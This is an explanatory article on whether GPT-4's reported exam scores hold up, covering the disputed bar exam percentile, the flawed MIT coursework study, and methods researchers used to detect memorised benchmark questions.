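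The same model could therefore reproduce or reconstruct solutions to one set of problems and work out answers to another. Memorization could raise scores most on Codeforces, where GPT-4 was weak on new problems and many accepted solutions were online. It could add little on school arithmetic, which GPT-4 could already do. A correction for one test therefore can't be applied to another, for example by assuming that GPT-4's MMLU score should fall by as much as its Codeforces results did. Checking each score requires new questions for that test, and no one had written any for most of the exams in OpenAI's report.

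## Disputed exam results: the bar exam and the MIT coursework

A score can be misleading even when the model has never seen the questions. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam probably came from a comparison with an unusually weak group of candidates. In June 2023, researchers reported a perfect score for GPT-4 on coursework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but their marking procedure could push almost any model's score towards 100%.

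### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam lasts 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. The 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points in total. Six essays are worth 120, and two practical tasks, such as writing a legal memo from supplied documents, are worth 80. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test behind OpenAI's claim. The first version came out at GPT-4's launch. Two of the four authors worked at Casetext, which had recently launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext (2023). Those two therefore had a commercial interest in a good result, but the team published GPT-4's essays so that others could mark them.

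The multiple-choice questions were official past questions that the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, sells as a practice paper. Narayanan and Kapoor had guessed in AI Snake Oil that the exam was new. The essay questions and practical tasks came from the July 2022 exam, held ten months after GPT-4's training cutoff. OpenAI searched the training data and found none of the questions.

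GPT-4 answered an average of 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly over several runs, compared with about 68% for human candidates. It did best on contracts (88.1%) and worst on civil procedure (61.1%), which was also the hardest subject for people.

For the written half, the researchers gave GPT-4 each part of a question separately, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of them, a law professor and a lawyer, marked the answers out of six by comparing them with sample "good" answers published by state bars. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the practical tasks.

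The researchers appear to have converted these marks to points proportionally, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and they awarded 70% of the points for both the essays (84 of 120) and the practical tasks (56 of 80). In the real exam, examiners rescale the written marks to match the spread of the multiple-choice scores, so the points for a 4.2 depend on how other candidates did. Proportional conversion is still reasonable near the pass mark, because a four, which most states treat as a pass, becomes 133 points out of 200, close to half of a pass mark of 270.

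The total was 297. OpenAI's figure of 298 includes one more point for the multiple-choice half.

### From 298 points to the top 10%

OpenAI did not explain how it turned 298 points into a percentile, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles for the exam. Eric Martínez tried to trace the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), which first circulated in May 2023. None of the score distributions OpenAI cited covered the bar exam. The best clue was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned an online percentile chart from "a recent exam administration".

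The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, similar exam. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, while the latest July chart puts GPT-4's score at about the 68th. Martínez could not prove that OpenAI had used a February chart, but of the two, only the February figures fit OpenAI's claim.

The February and July candidates are very different groups. Most law graduates first take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates had taken the exam before. In February 2023, 35% of the state's repeat candidates passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. On the Illinois charts, the median score is about 264 in February and 282 in July.

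The July figures also include repeat candidates, who make up about 23% of the national total and score 16 points lower on the multiple-choice half. Martínez therefore made a separate estimate for first-time candidates. Their average multiple-choice score was 143.8 out of 200, and he assumed the same average for the written half, for an average total of 287.6. He estimated the spread of total scores from New York's pass mark and pass rate, assuming a normal distribution, or bell curve.

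His results imply a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 34 points. GPT-4's 298 is then

(298 − 287.6) ÷ 34 ≈ 0.31

standard deviations above the average, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270. On his assumptions, that is about 30 of every 100 first-time candidates. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including the 30 who failed, so it outscores 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 46%. Martínez's simulation gave 45%, but the paper's abstract gives 48%, apparently by mistake.

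| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figure of 15 is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it by removing all written scores below 135, half the pass mark. But a candidate with a weak written score can still pass by doing well on the multiple-choice questions, so some of the scores he removed belonged to people who had passed.

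First-time candidates are the right group for comparing GPT-4 with new law graduates, and those who passed are the right group for comparing it with qualified lawyers. GPT-4 falls well below the top 10% of either group, though OpenAI had described its percentiles as conservative. Karen Sloan of Reuters reported that GPT-4 could outperform most law school graduates on the exam, and Martínez's figures for first-time candidates still support that.

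Even a correct percentile may overstate GPT-4's ability relative to human candidates, because they have little reason to score far above the pass mark. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez, speaking at a New York State Bar Association course, compared this to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. A recruit who runs it in just under seven minutes may be able to run much faster.

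### Doubts about the essay marks

Martínez confirmed the multiple-choice result. He ran GPT-4 on the same official questions 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly what Katz and colleagues had found. The score varied with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given solved examples and detailed instructions. Those scores would put it at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates on that half of the exam.

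He had more serious doubts about the written half. Official markers use a detailed guide for each question, train beforehand, and practise on a shared set of 30 anonymous answers until they mark consistently. Katz and colleagues did not report using any official marking guide, and the two who marked the answers knew that a model had written them. The sample answers they used came from Maryland candidates who had passed, but nobody outside the state's bar board knew what marks those answers had received. Other lawyers marked some of GPT-4's answers without knowing who had written them, and gave marks at least as high as the first two markers had. Deliberate favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the marks, but those lawyers also seem to have had no marking guide.

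Martínez also found the essay result suspicious because GPT-4's percentiles were no higher than GPT-3.5's on the two AP English exams and the GRE essays, which also test writing. This is weak evidence, since bar exam essays mainly require candidates to apply legal rules to a set of facts. A model that knows more law should score higher on them even if it writes no better.

GPT-4 probably did pass the bar exam, since it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270. At the rate Katz and colleagues used to convert marks to points, they would have had to overmark every answer by more than 0.8 out of 6 to turn a fail into a pass.

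The percentile is much more sensitive to marking errors. Martínez calculated that if the written score were nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half. Nine points is about a quarter of a mark per answer, and two careful markers could easily differ by that much. On the whole exam, the same change would lower GPT-4 from the 62nd percentile to about the 52nd.

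Katz and colleagues published the journal version of their paper almost a year after Martínez's first draft. It lists his paper among its references and keeps the score of 297, but its main text compares GPT-4 with pass marks and average candidates and gives no percentile for the whole exam. The researchers acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official marking process, but argue that their cautious marking and the outside opinions make it unlikely that any errors changed their conclusions. This is a good reply to doubts about whether GPT-4 passed, but it does not support the claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile.

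### A perfect score on MIT coursework

In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions and parts of questions from problem sets, exams and other work in 30 MIT courses in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). According to the abstract, GPT-4 achieved "a perfect solve rate" on a test set without image-based questions. The test set contained 288 questions, but people who shared the paper on Twitter often described the result as 100% on the whole curriculum.

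GPT-4 took the test in stages. After each stage, it marked its own answers from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the official solutions. Only questions that had not received full marks went on to the next stage.

| What the researchers added at each stage | Share of questions with full marks so far |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only the question | 90% |
| The three most similar questions, with answers | 93% |
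| An instruction to reason step by step | 95% |
| An instruction to criticise and correct its answer | 97% |
| Instructions to answer as various experts | 100% |

The paper drew wide attention on 16 June, and three final-year MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, began to examine its data that day. Within two hours they suspected that the test set was faulty, and they soon published a detailed critique.

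Analytics India Magazine reported that some of the questions were incomplete and could not be answered from the information given. This alone makes a perfect score suspicious, because GPT-4 could get full marks on an unanswerable question only if it had received the answer from somewhere else or the marking was wrong.

One source of answers was the second stage, in which the researchers gave GPT-4 three worked examples. Using examples is normal practice, but here a program chose the questions most similar to the one GPT-4 had to answer. University problems often have several parts, and the researchers had copied each problem's introduction into all of its parts, so the parts shared much of their text and the program would tend to choose them as examples for one another. If part (a) asks for a formula and part (b) asks for its value at a given point, the solution to (b) may contain the answer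 to (a). Chowdhuri and colleagues found that some examples were nearly identical to the test questions or their answers, and compared GPT-4 to a student who gets the answers just before the test.

This form of leakage is unrelated to how OpenAI trained GPT-4. A model that had never seen any MIT coursework would have benefited just as much, and a perfect search of the training data would not have revealed the problem.

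GPT-4 had no examples in the first stage, so the leaked examples cannot explain the 90% there, but the marking probably can. The students ran the questions through GPT-4 again without examples and had people mark the answers. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were either mostly correct or invalid. The students had not finished checking these marks, and Analytics India Magazine reports 62.5% for the rerun, perhaps from another stage of the marking. With a sample of 96, the result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but both figures are far below 90%.

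If those 96 answers are typical, GPT-4 was a very lenient marker. Even if it gave full marks to the 68% of answers that the human markers did not call incorrect, it would also have had to give full marks to about two-thirds of the incorrect ones to reach 90%.

Repeated attempts made the effect of lenient marking worse. The paper describes sending questions without full marks to the next method "until achieving a perfect score". Suppose that GPT-4 always gets a certain question wrong and that the marker mistakenly accepts one wrong answer in three. The chance that it accepts at least one of five attempts is

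1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%.

With enough attempts, a question is almost certain to count as solved. The procedure also never rechecked answers that already had full marks, so the total could only rise.

Iddo Drori, the last-named of the paper's 15 authors, had explained the thinking behind these methods in slides from February 2023, before GPT-4's release. He argued that a model should have at least the same ways of learning as people, including worked examples and several attempts. Students do learn from examples and check their work, but in an exam nobody with the answer key tells them which answers to try again. Drori also reported in the slides that ChatGPT solved only a third of the curriculum, while the group's approaches solved all of it. A perfect score reveals little about GPT-4 if one was already possible with a much weaker model.

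The paper's other senior researchers soon distanced themselves from its release, and three of them, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, issued a public statement about it on 24 June. According to iSchools' *News Feature*, summarising an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education, some of the researchers had not expected the paper to appear online when it did. Solar-Lezama also said that MIT instructors had not permitted the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had. The students blamed the supervising researchers for the errors and asked readers not to hold the undergraduates responsible.

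Later studies also found that AI could do a large share of university coursework, but they do not validate the 2023 result, which depended on faulty marking. EPFL's *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) reports that systems like GPT-4 could answer up to 85% of university assessment questions correctly. According to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*, a 2026 MIT report concluded that AI could credibly complete most undergraduate assignments.

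### Can an exam for people measure a model?

A language model's exam result would be hard to interpret even with a fair comparison group and careful marking. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the linguist Emily Bender's objection that tests designed for people lack construct validity when a model takes them, because a model that passes may lack the untested abilities that people who pass usually have.

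Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat an example from zoology. Anyone who works in a laboratory or a barnyard needs to know that an animal is born, lives for a while and dies, and that its lifespan depends partly on its species and partly on luck. Biology exams don't test this because every student knows it. A model that gets these facts wrong could therefore pass the exam, and its score would not show the problem.

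The bar exam has a similar gap. Its practical tasks give candidates all the legal sources they need, so the tasks do not test whether candidates can find real ones. Examiners have little reason to worry that a law graduate will invent a court case. Katz and colleagues themselves warn that GPT-4 may invent sources and recommend human review of its work.

Melanie Mitchell told VentureBeat that a model can draw on patterns of reasoning in its vast training text, which works well in some cases and badly in others. People presumably solve the same problems in a more general way, so a correct answer from a person is better evidence that they will be right next time than one from a model. She said nobody yet understood the models well enough to know whether they could ever reason as people do.

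Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than like the work lawyers do. Training on past questions might therefore raise a model's exam score more than its usefulness, even if none of those questions appears in the test. The same is true of people to some extent, since most bar candidates take prep courses, but they have also spent three years at law school.

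Exams may still track progress, even if a score of 75% does not mean the same for a model as for a lawyer. A model that scores 75% may generally be better than one that scores 50%, and the multiple-choice results that Katz and colleagues collected for a series of OpenAI models mostly support this.

| Model | Multiple-choice questions correct |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 8.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 22.8% |
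| text-babbage-001 | 23.9% |
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3) | 34.2% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT, early version | 49.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% |

The scores of the four strongest models rise in the order most users would have ranked them, but Curie and Babbage scored too close to the 25% expected from random guessing to tell which is better. Ada's 8.5% is far below chance, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

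GPT-4 also scored well above GPT-3.5 on three German medical licensing exams. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* reports average scores of 85% for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 76% for medical students. GPT-4 scored 91% on the April 2022 exam, which came after the training cutoff, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain its lead.

When models are closer in ability, their ranking can depend on the exam. The MIT paper tested several open models on its own questions and on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logical reasoning questions. StableVicuna-13B scored higher than the larger LLaMA-65B on the MIT questions (48% to 39%) but lower on ReClor (42% to 65%). GPT-4's lenient marking may have distorted the MIT scores, so the comparison is rough. Still, neither exam alone could have shown which model was better overall.

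Comparisons between models also fail when one developer has trained on the test and another has not. Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on reworded MMLU questions, and it almost matched GPT-4 on that benchmark despite being a much weaker model.

Exams are also a poor guide to the size of an improvement. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5's bar exam result by 80 percentile points, from the 10th to the 90th. Martínez estimated the gain at 60 points when the models were compared with first-time candidates, from the 2nd to the 62nd. Both gains are large, but neither measures how much more legal work GPT-4 could do.

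Finding that out requires tests on the work itself. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested comparing models with professionals who have internet access, because a closed-book exam puts people at a disadvantage they do not have at work. They thought it would be better still to study whether professionals' work improves when they use the models. They knew of two promising early studies, one on programming and one on writing. OpenAI's exam results included no such tests for law or medicine.

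## Prompting GPT-4 to reveal memorised test material

Some researchers tried to get GPT-4 to reproduce parts of its training data. Most had only black-box access, so they could send prompts and read the output but not see the model's weights or data. In most of their methods, the researcher gives the model part of a published text and asks for a missing detail that is very hard to work out. A model that supplies the detail has probably trained on the text, or on a page that quotes it.

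### Contest links and canary strings

Narayanan and Kapoor used the simplest prompt, the title of a Codeforces problem. They report in AI Snake Oil that GPT-4 replied with a link to the exact contest where the problem had appeared, and gave the contest's round number, though it was off by one. Since the model had no internet access, they concluded that memorisation was the only explanation.

GPT-4 is very unlikely to have guessed the link, because a Codeforces link contains the contest's number, which the title doesn't reveal. The wrong round number also looks like imperfect recall. But titles and links appear together on many pages without solutions, such as lists of past contests, so GPT-4 could have learned where a problem came from without learning how to solve it. The date comparisons are better evidence about the solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also didn't say how many titles they tried,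 and Roberts and colleagues found little sign of recall when they gave problem numbers and asked for titles.

A canary string is a code that marks test files for removal from training data. It can also be used to probe what a model was trained on, since a model that can reproduce the string must have trained on some text containing it. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a report that GPT-4's base model, the version before post-training, could reproduce the BIG-bench canary. That canary includes a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, which has more than 10³⁶ possible values, so guessing can be ruled out.

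People also quote canary strings on pages that contain no test questions, so the string alone doesn't show that GPT-4 trained on BIG-bench. The same report gives stronger evidence, which is that the base model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks. These included one on simple arithmetic and one based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. This agrees with OpenAI's admission about BIG-bench and casts no doubt on OpenAI's published scores, which don't include the benchmark.

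### Names missing from novels

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested which novels GPT-4 had memorised. They wanted to know whether literary scholars could trust the model's analysis of books. Exam scores raise the same problem, because the model may have memorised the test material.

"Speak, Memory: An Archaeology of Books Known to ChatGPT/GPT-4" used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and no other names. The researchers replaced the name with a blank, told the model it had seen the passage in training, and asked for the missing name. Only the exact name counted as correct. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, the narrator silently curses someone for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate".

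One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 was right for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book and 57% of those from *1984*. It averaged 24% on novels published before 1923 but 3% on bestsellers from 1924 onwards.

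The result for *Alice* probably overstates how many passages GPT-4 remembered, since a model that recognises the book from its style can answer "Alice" nearly every time. GPT-4 must still have learned about the book, but possibly from quotations and study guides. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on books with more text on the web. For books published before 1928, the correlation between its score and the number of Google results for short extracts was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly.

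The researchers also checked one positive result against actual training data. BERT, an older Google model, scored about zero on nearly every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. BERT had trained on a public collection called BookCorpus, and the researchers found the novel there. This is good evidence that the method can detect a book in the training data and that a score as low as 13% can be meaningful.

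A low score is harder to interpret, because a model may have trained on a text too few times to recite it. *OWL* (2025), a study of memorised literature, used the same kind of test and found high scores for famous books such as *Of Mice and Men* and near-zero scores for less prominent ones. Most exam papers have far fewer copies online than *Alice*, so a recall test could easily miss them.

When GPT-4 gave a wrong name, the name was about four times as likely to be associated with the books it had memorised best as with those it had memorised least. Memorised text can therefore affect a model's answers about other texts.

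### Finishing a test question

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested GPT-4's memory of seven datasets used to train and evaluate language models. They told the model the dataset's name and gave it the first part of an item, along with the item's label, or correct classification, if it had one. They then asked it to write the rest exactly as it appeared in the dataset. In a second version of the prompt, they left out the dataset's name and asked only for a suitable ending.

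One item came from WNLI, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In the first sentence, a dog chased a cat, which ran up a tree, and "it waited at the top". The missing second sentence was labelled as following from the first. When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which matched the dataset exactly. Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence about the cat being in the tree after the chase.

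The researchers drew ten random items from each part of a dataset, such as its training or test set, and used two rules to decide whether the model had trained on that part. Under the first rule, they concluded that it had if naming the dataset made the completions significantly more similar to the originals. Under the second, they concluded this if at least one of the ten completions was an exact copy or at least two were near-exact copies. For the second rule, they had GPT-4 compare the completions with the originals, using examples that people had judged.

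The second rule gave evidence that GPT-4 had trained on the test or validation sets of three datasets: WNLI, AG News (news articles sorted by topic) and XSum (articles with one-sentence summaries). It also flagged the training sets of AG News, WNLI, IMDB and RTE. It gave no such evidence for the other two, Yelp and SAMSum. OpenAI had not used any of the seven datasets to advertise GPT-4's abilities, so these results don't directly affect its published scores.

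Golchin and Surdeanu report an accuracy of 92% to 100% for the second rule. This figure measures how often the rule's results matched the judgements of two human experts who assessed the same completions by the same standard. It shows that GPT-4 can recognise a near copy, but it does not show that the dataset was in GPT-4's training data.

"Time Travel in LLMs" also reports two better tests of its method. After further training on parts of three datasets it had not seemed to remember, GPT-3.5 produced at least one exact copy from each. GPT-4 produced at least two near-exact copies of training questions from GSM8K, some of which OpenAI had said it included in the model's training. Both tests show that the method can find material a model has trained on, but not how often it raises a false alarm.

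The WNLI example suggests how the test could produce a false alarm. In WNLI, the second sentence usually repeats part of the first with the pronoun replaced. A model that has learned this format and can solve the puzzle would write "The cat waited at the top" even if the item was not in its training data. The researchers argue that when naming the dataset improves the match, "the improvement can only be explained by contamination", but the name also indicates what kind of sentence to write. This objection is much weaker for AG News and XSum, where the missing text is harder to predict.

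The method can also miss a lot of memorised material, because ten items is a small sample. If GPT-4 could recite 5% of a dataset, a test of ten random items would find no exact copies about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Nori and colleagues used a similar method to look for medical exam questions in GPT-4's memory. They gave the model the first half of each question and compared its continuation with the real second half, character by character. Their measure of similarity is roughly

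1 − (number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other ÷ the largest number that could be needed).

A similarity of 0.95 or more counted as a near-exact match. If the second half is 200 characters long and GPT-4 gets eight of them wrong, the similarity is 0.96, which is high enough, but 12 wrong characters lower it to 0.94, which is below the threshold.

GPT-4 reproduced 17% of the questions the researchers tried from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia, with 99% overlap. On the medical licensing questions, the overlap never reached 50%. The SQuAD result makes the medical result more informative because it shows that GPT-4 would reproduce test questions under this prompt if it had memorised them well enough. The researchers wrote that their detector had "high precision but unknown recall", meaning that its hits are probably real but that it may miss many memorised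 questions. Their follow-up study, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), repeats the warning that no such method can guarantee that a model has not seen the data.

A model can also fail to recite a text because its developer has trained it not to. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried an earlier method, asking GPT-4 for the first items of a dataset, its responses were inconclusive for all 14 dataset parts they tested. They thought the likely reason was OpenAI's safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text.

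Another prompt avoids this problem but provides weaker evidence. *MEGA* (2023), a study of language models in many languages, asked GPT-4 to fill in the public description of each dataset and treated a correct description as grounds for suspicion. But research papers also describe datasets without reprinting their questions, so a model can describe a test correctly without having been trained on its questions.

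### Asking for a hidden wrong answer

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported the most striking result for one of OpenAI's headline benchmarks. The researchers gave GPT-4 a multiple-choice question with one wrong option hidden, told it the correct option, and asked it to fill in the hidden one. Only the exact wording counted as correct. They hid a wrong option because a model can often work out the right answer, but a question may have hundreds of plausible wrong ones.

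For example, one MMLU question asks which of the options is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China. When the researchers hid another option, ChatGPT filled in "Drug traffickers", exactly as in the original.

To make guessing harder, they removed questions with yes-or-no options, mathematical symbols or very similar options. The table shows how often each model gave the hidden option for the remaining questions.

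| Benchmark | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 52% | 0% | 1% |
| WinoGrande | 12% | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% | 12% | 2% | 15% |
| HellaSwag | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenbookQA | 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| PIQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 2023 text sometimes gives ChatGPT's MMLU figure as 57%, but its table and Deng and colleagues' published version (2024) both give 52%.

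GPT-4's 57% is very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own estimate that about 0.6% of MMLU was in the training data. Guessing could account for some of the hits. If GPT-4 would guess a share *g* of the hidden options for new questions, and its total hit rate is *r*, the formula from the GSM8K comparison, rearranged, gives the smallest share of questions it must have seen:

(*r* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*).

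GPT-4's hit rate (*r*) was 57%. If it could guess 5% of the options (*g*), it must have seen at least 55% of the questions. Even if it could guess 30%, it must have seen at least 39%. OpenAI's figure of 0.6% could be right only if nearly all the hits were guesses.

That seems unlikely, because OpenbookQA's options are also usually short, and GPT-4 guessed only 1% of them. The near-zero MMLU results for Llama 2 and Mistral are a less useful comparison. Deng and colleagues found that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer regardless of the instructions, and a model that misunderstands the task will score zero even if it has memorised the test.

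OpenAI's figure could be accurate for the data it searched but too low for the model Deng and colleagues tested. They used a finished model, possibly a later version, so MMLU questions could have entered through post-training, which OpenAI's search did not cover, or through an update. The questions left after filtering may also have been unusually easy to guess. Deng and colleagues had no new questions in the same style to measure this, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

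Even a genuine hit doesn't show that the model had learned the right answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* describes an MMLU question that appears on a web page without its options or answer. A page could also list the options without marking the correct one.

There is a limit to how much memorisation could have raised GPT-4's MMLU score. In the worst case, GPT-4 would have memorised the right answer to every question whose hidden option it could supply, and these would have made up 57% of the whole benchmark. It would still have had to answer about 68% of the other questions correctly to reach its overall score of 86.4%. The real effect was probably much smaller. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between how closely GPT-4 reproduced a hidden option and whether it answered the question correctly.

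The results also suggest that memorisation doesn't explain most of GPT-4's improvement on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, but its rate of correctly supplying the hidden options was only 5 points higher. If memorisation inflated both scores, it probably inflated them by similar amounts.

The researchers also hid an important word in each question from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4 supplied the word 17% of the time, and 29% when the prompt included the web address of the question's source. The researchers treated the improvement as a possible sign of contamination, but a web address often contains the page's topic, so it may instead have made the word easier to guess.

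### A statistical test based on question order

None of these methods gives a reliable figure for the chance of a false alarm. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that does, using the order of the questions in a benchmark's published file.

The order of questions in many benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other. A model that has trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and so may assign the published order a higher probability.

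Suppose a test has four questions, which can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The researcher enters the test in each order and has the model calculate the probability of the whole text. If the model has never seen the test, the published order has a 1 in 24 chance, about 4%, of being the most probable. If the published order is the most probable, either that happened by chance or the model was trained on the file.

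Real benchmarks have far too many possible orders to try them all, so the researcher compares the published order with a random sample. If *k* of *m* shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the chance of a result at least this extreme for an unseen test is about

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1).

With 99 shuffled versions, none of them more probable than the original, this is 1%.

Oren and colleagues also developed a more sensitive version. They divide the benchmark into, say, 50 groups of neighbouring questions and shuffle the questions within each group. For each group, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. If the model has never seen the file, the differences should be positive about as often as negative, such as +0.8, −1.1 and +0.2. If most are positive, such as +2.1, +1.4 and +1.9, a standard statistical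 test shows how unlikely this would be by chance.

The test presents a model with the same questions in different orders and compares the probability it assigns to each order. The result is positive if the probability of the published order is too high to be chance. Outsiders could not run this test on GPT-4 in 2023 because, as Chang and colleagues note, OpenAI's interface did not provide word probabilities. Nor could researchers estimate them by requesting the text many times and counting how often it appeared, because even if GPT-4 gave each word in a 100-word passage a probability of 20%, the whole passage would have a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁰.

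OpenAI could have run the test itself or given auditors the necessary access. Nori and colleagues did obtain GPT-4's probabilities for the options in their multiple-choice questions.

To see what the test could detect, Oren and colleagues added ten benchmarks to a small model's training data. The test detected all seven benchmarks that they had included at least ten times and none of the three included once. In further trials, it became reliable at about four copies. A negative result therefore does not rule out a single copy, though earlier research they cite suggests that one copy barely affects scores. The test also detects only the published file, so it would miss reworded questions or the same questions scattered across many websites.

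The test can give false alarms if the published order isn't arbitrary. If a file groups similar questions together, a model may assign that order a higher probability without having trained on it. This happened with MMLU, which has 57 files, one for each subject. The test flagged 14 of the files for models that could not have trained on them, because the models were older than MMLU or had trained only on medical research papers. The researchers excluded these files and found weak signs that Llama 2 and Mistral had trained on some of the others. They found no evidence of contamination for most of the other benchmarks and open models they tried.

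*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every open model it tried except one version of Google's Gemma. One benchmark, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If its file keeps these questions together, a model might assign a higher probability to the published order for that reason alone. Running the test on models that could not have seen the benchmark would make the result more convincing.

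### Later evidence on reliability

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers had tested many detectors on older benchmarks, whereas developers now judge models on harder tasks such as mathematics and programming. The same objection applies to the early work on GPT-4. Golchin and Surdeanu's seven datasets consist mostly of news, reviews and short passages, and success in finding memorised news articles doesn't show that a method would find a memorised chemistry exam.

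*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) combined three detectors to select uncontaminated pairs of models and benchmarks from 14 models and four benchmarks. Two were the hidden-option and question-order tests. The third, Min-K% Prob, averages the probabilities a model assigns to the least likely words in a text, on the theory that a text from its training data will contain fewer improbable words. Using several detectors reduces the risk of missing contamination, but they share some weaknesses. All three could miss a test that appeared in the training data only once or only in reworded form.

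*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) shows that contamination detection methods can still give very different results. A search for copies of the text of 513 MMLU questions found contamination in 13.8%. A test that asked six models to fill in missing parts of the same questions flagged an average of 72.5%. The two methods measure different things, but the second figure is so high partly because the study counted incomplete matches. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the missing text but never reproduced it exactly.

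The study interprets this as a diffuse kind of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that a capable model can often guess something close to a missing phrase. As evidence of memorisation, the study reports that its methods ranked subject areas by contamination in the same order, and that the models did worse on reworded questions. On questions that referred to their subject indirectly, scores fell by an average of 7 percentage points. But indirect questions may also be harder for a model that has memorised nothing. The study estimates that contamination raised scores by a fairly small amount, 3 to 5.4 percentage points depending on the subject area.

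A better way to measure guessing is to try the same prompt on questions that no model can have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with newly generated questions on finance and machine learning. It hid options from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using only questions whose options were short phrases, numbers or formulas. The models supplied a small percentage of the hidden options exactly, much lower than the percentage on three existing benchmarks.

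These much newer models could rarely guess the options of a new question, which supports the view that most of GPT-4's correct guesses on MMLU came from memory. The comparison is indirect, because the subjects differ and MMLU's options may be more predictable. Deng and colleagues' result is still the best evidence from outside OpenAI that GPT-4 had seen a large part of MMLU, but it can't show how much of the 86.4% score depended on having seen those questions.

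## What outsiders could not check without the training data

To work out how far memorised questions raised a score, a researcher needs to know how many of the questions were in the training data and how well the model did on those questions. Only OpenAI could measure either for GPT-4.

### The score formula

A reported score is a weighted average of the scores on leaked and new questions:

*S* = *cM* + (1 − *c*)*G*.

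Here *S* is the reported score, *c* the share of questions that leaked into the training data, *M* the model's score on the leaked questions and *G* its clean score. Solving for the clean score gives

*G* = (*S* − *cM*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test and gets 90% of any leaked questions right. Its score on the questions that didn't leak would be 60% if none leaked, about 47% if 30% leaked, and 30% if half leaked. Outsiders see the same overall score of 60% in all three cases, so they can't tell from it how many questions leaked.

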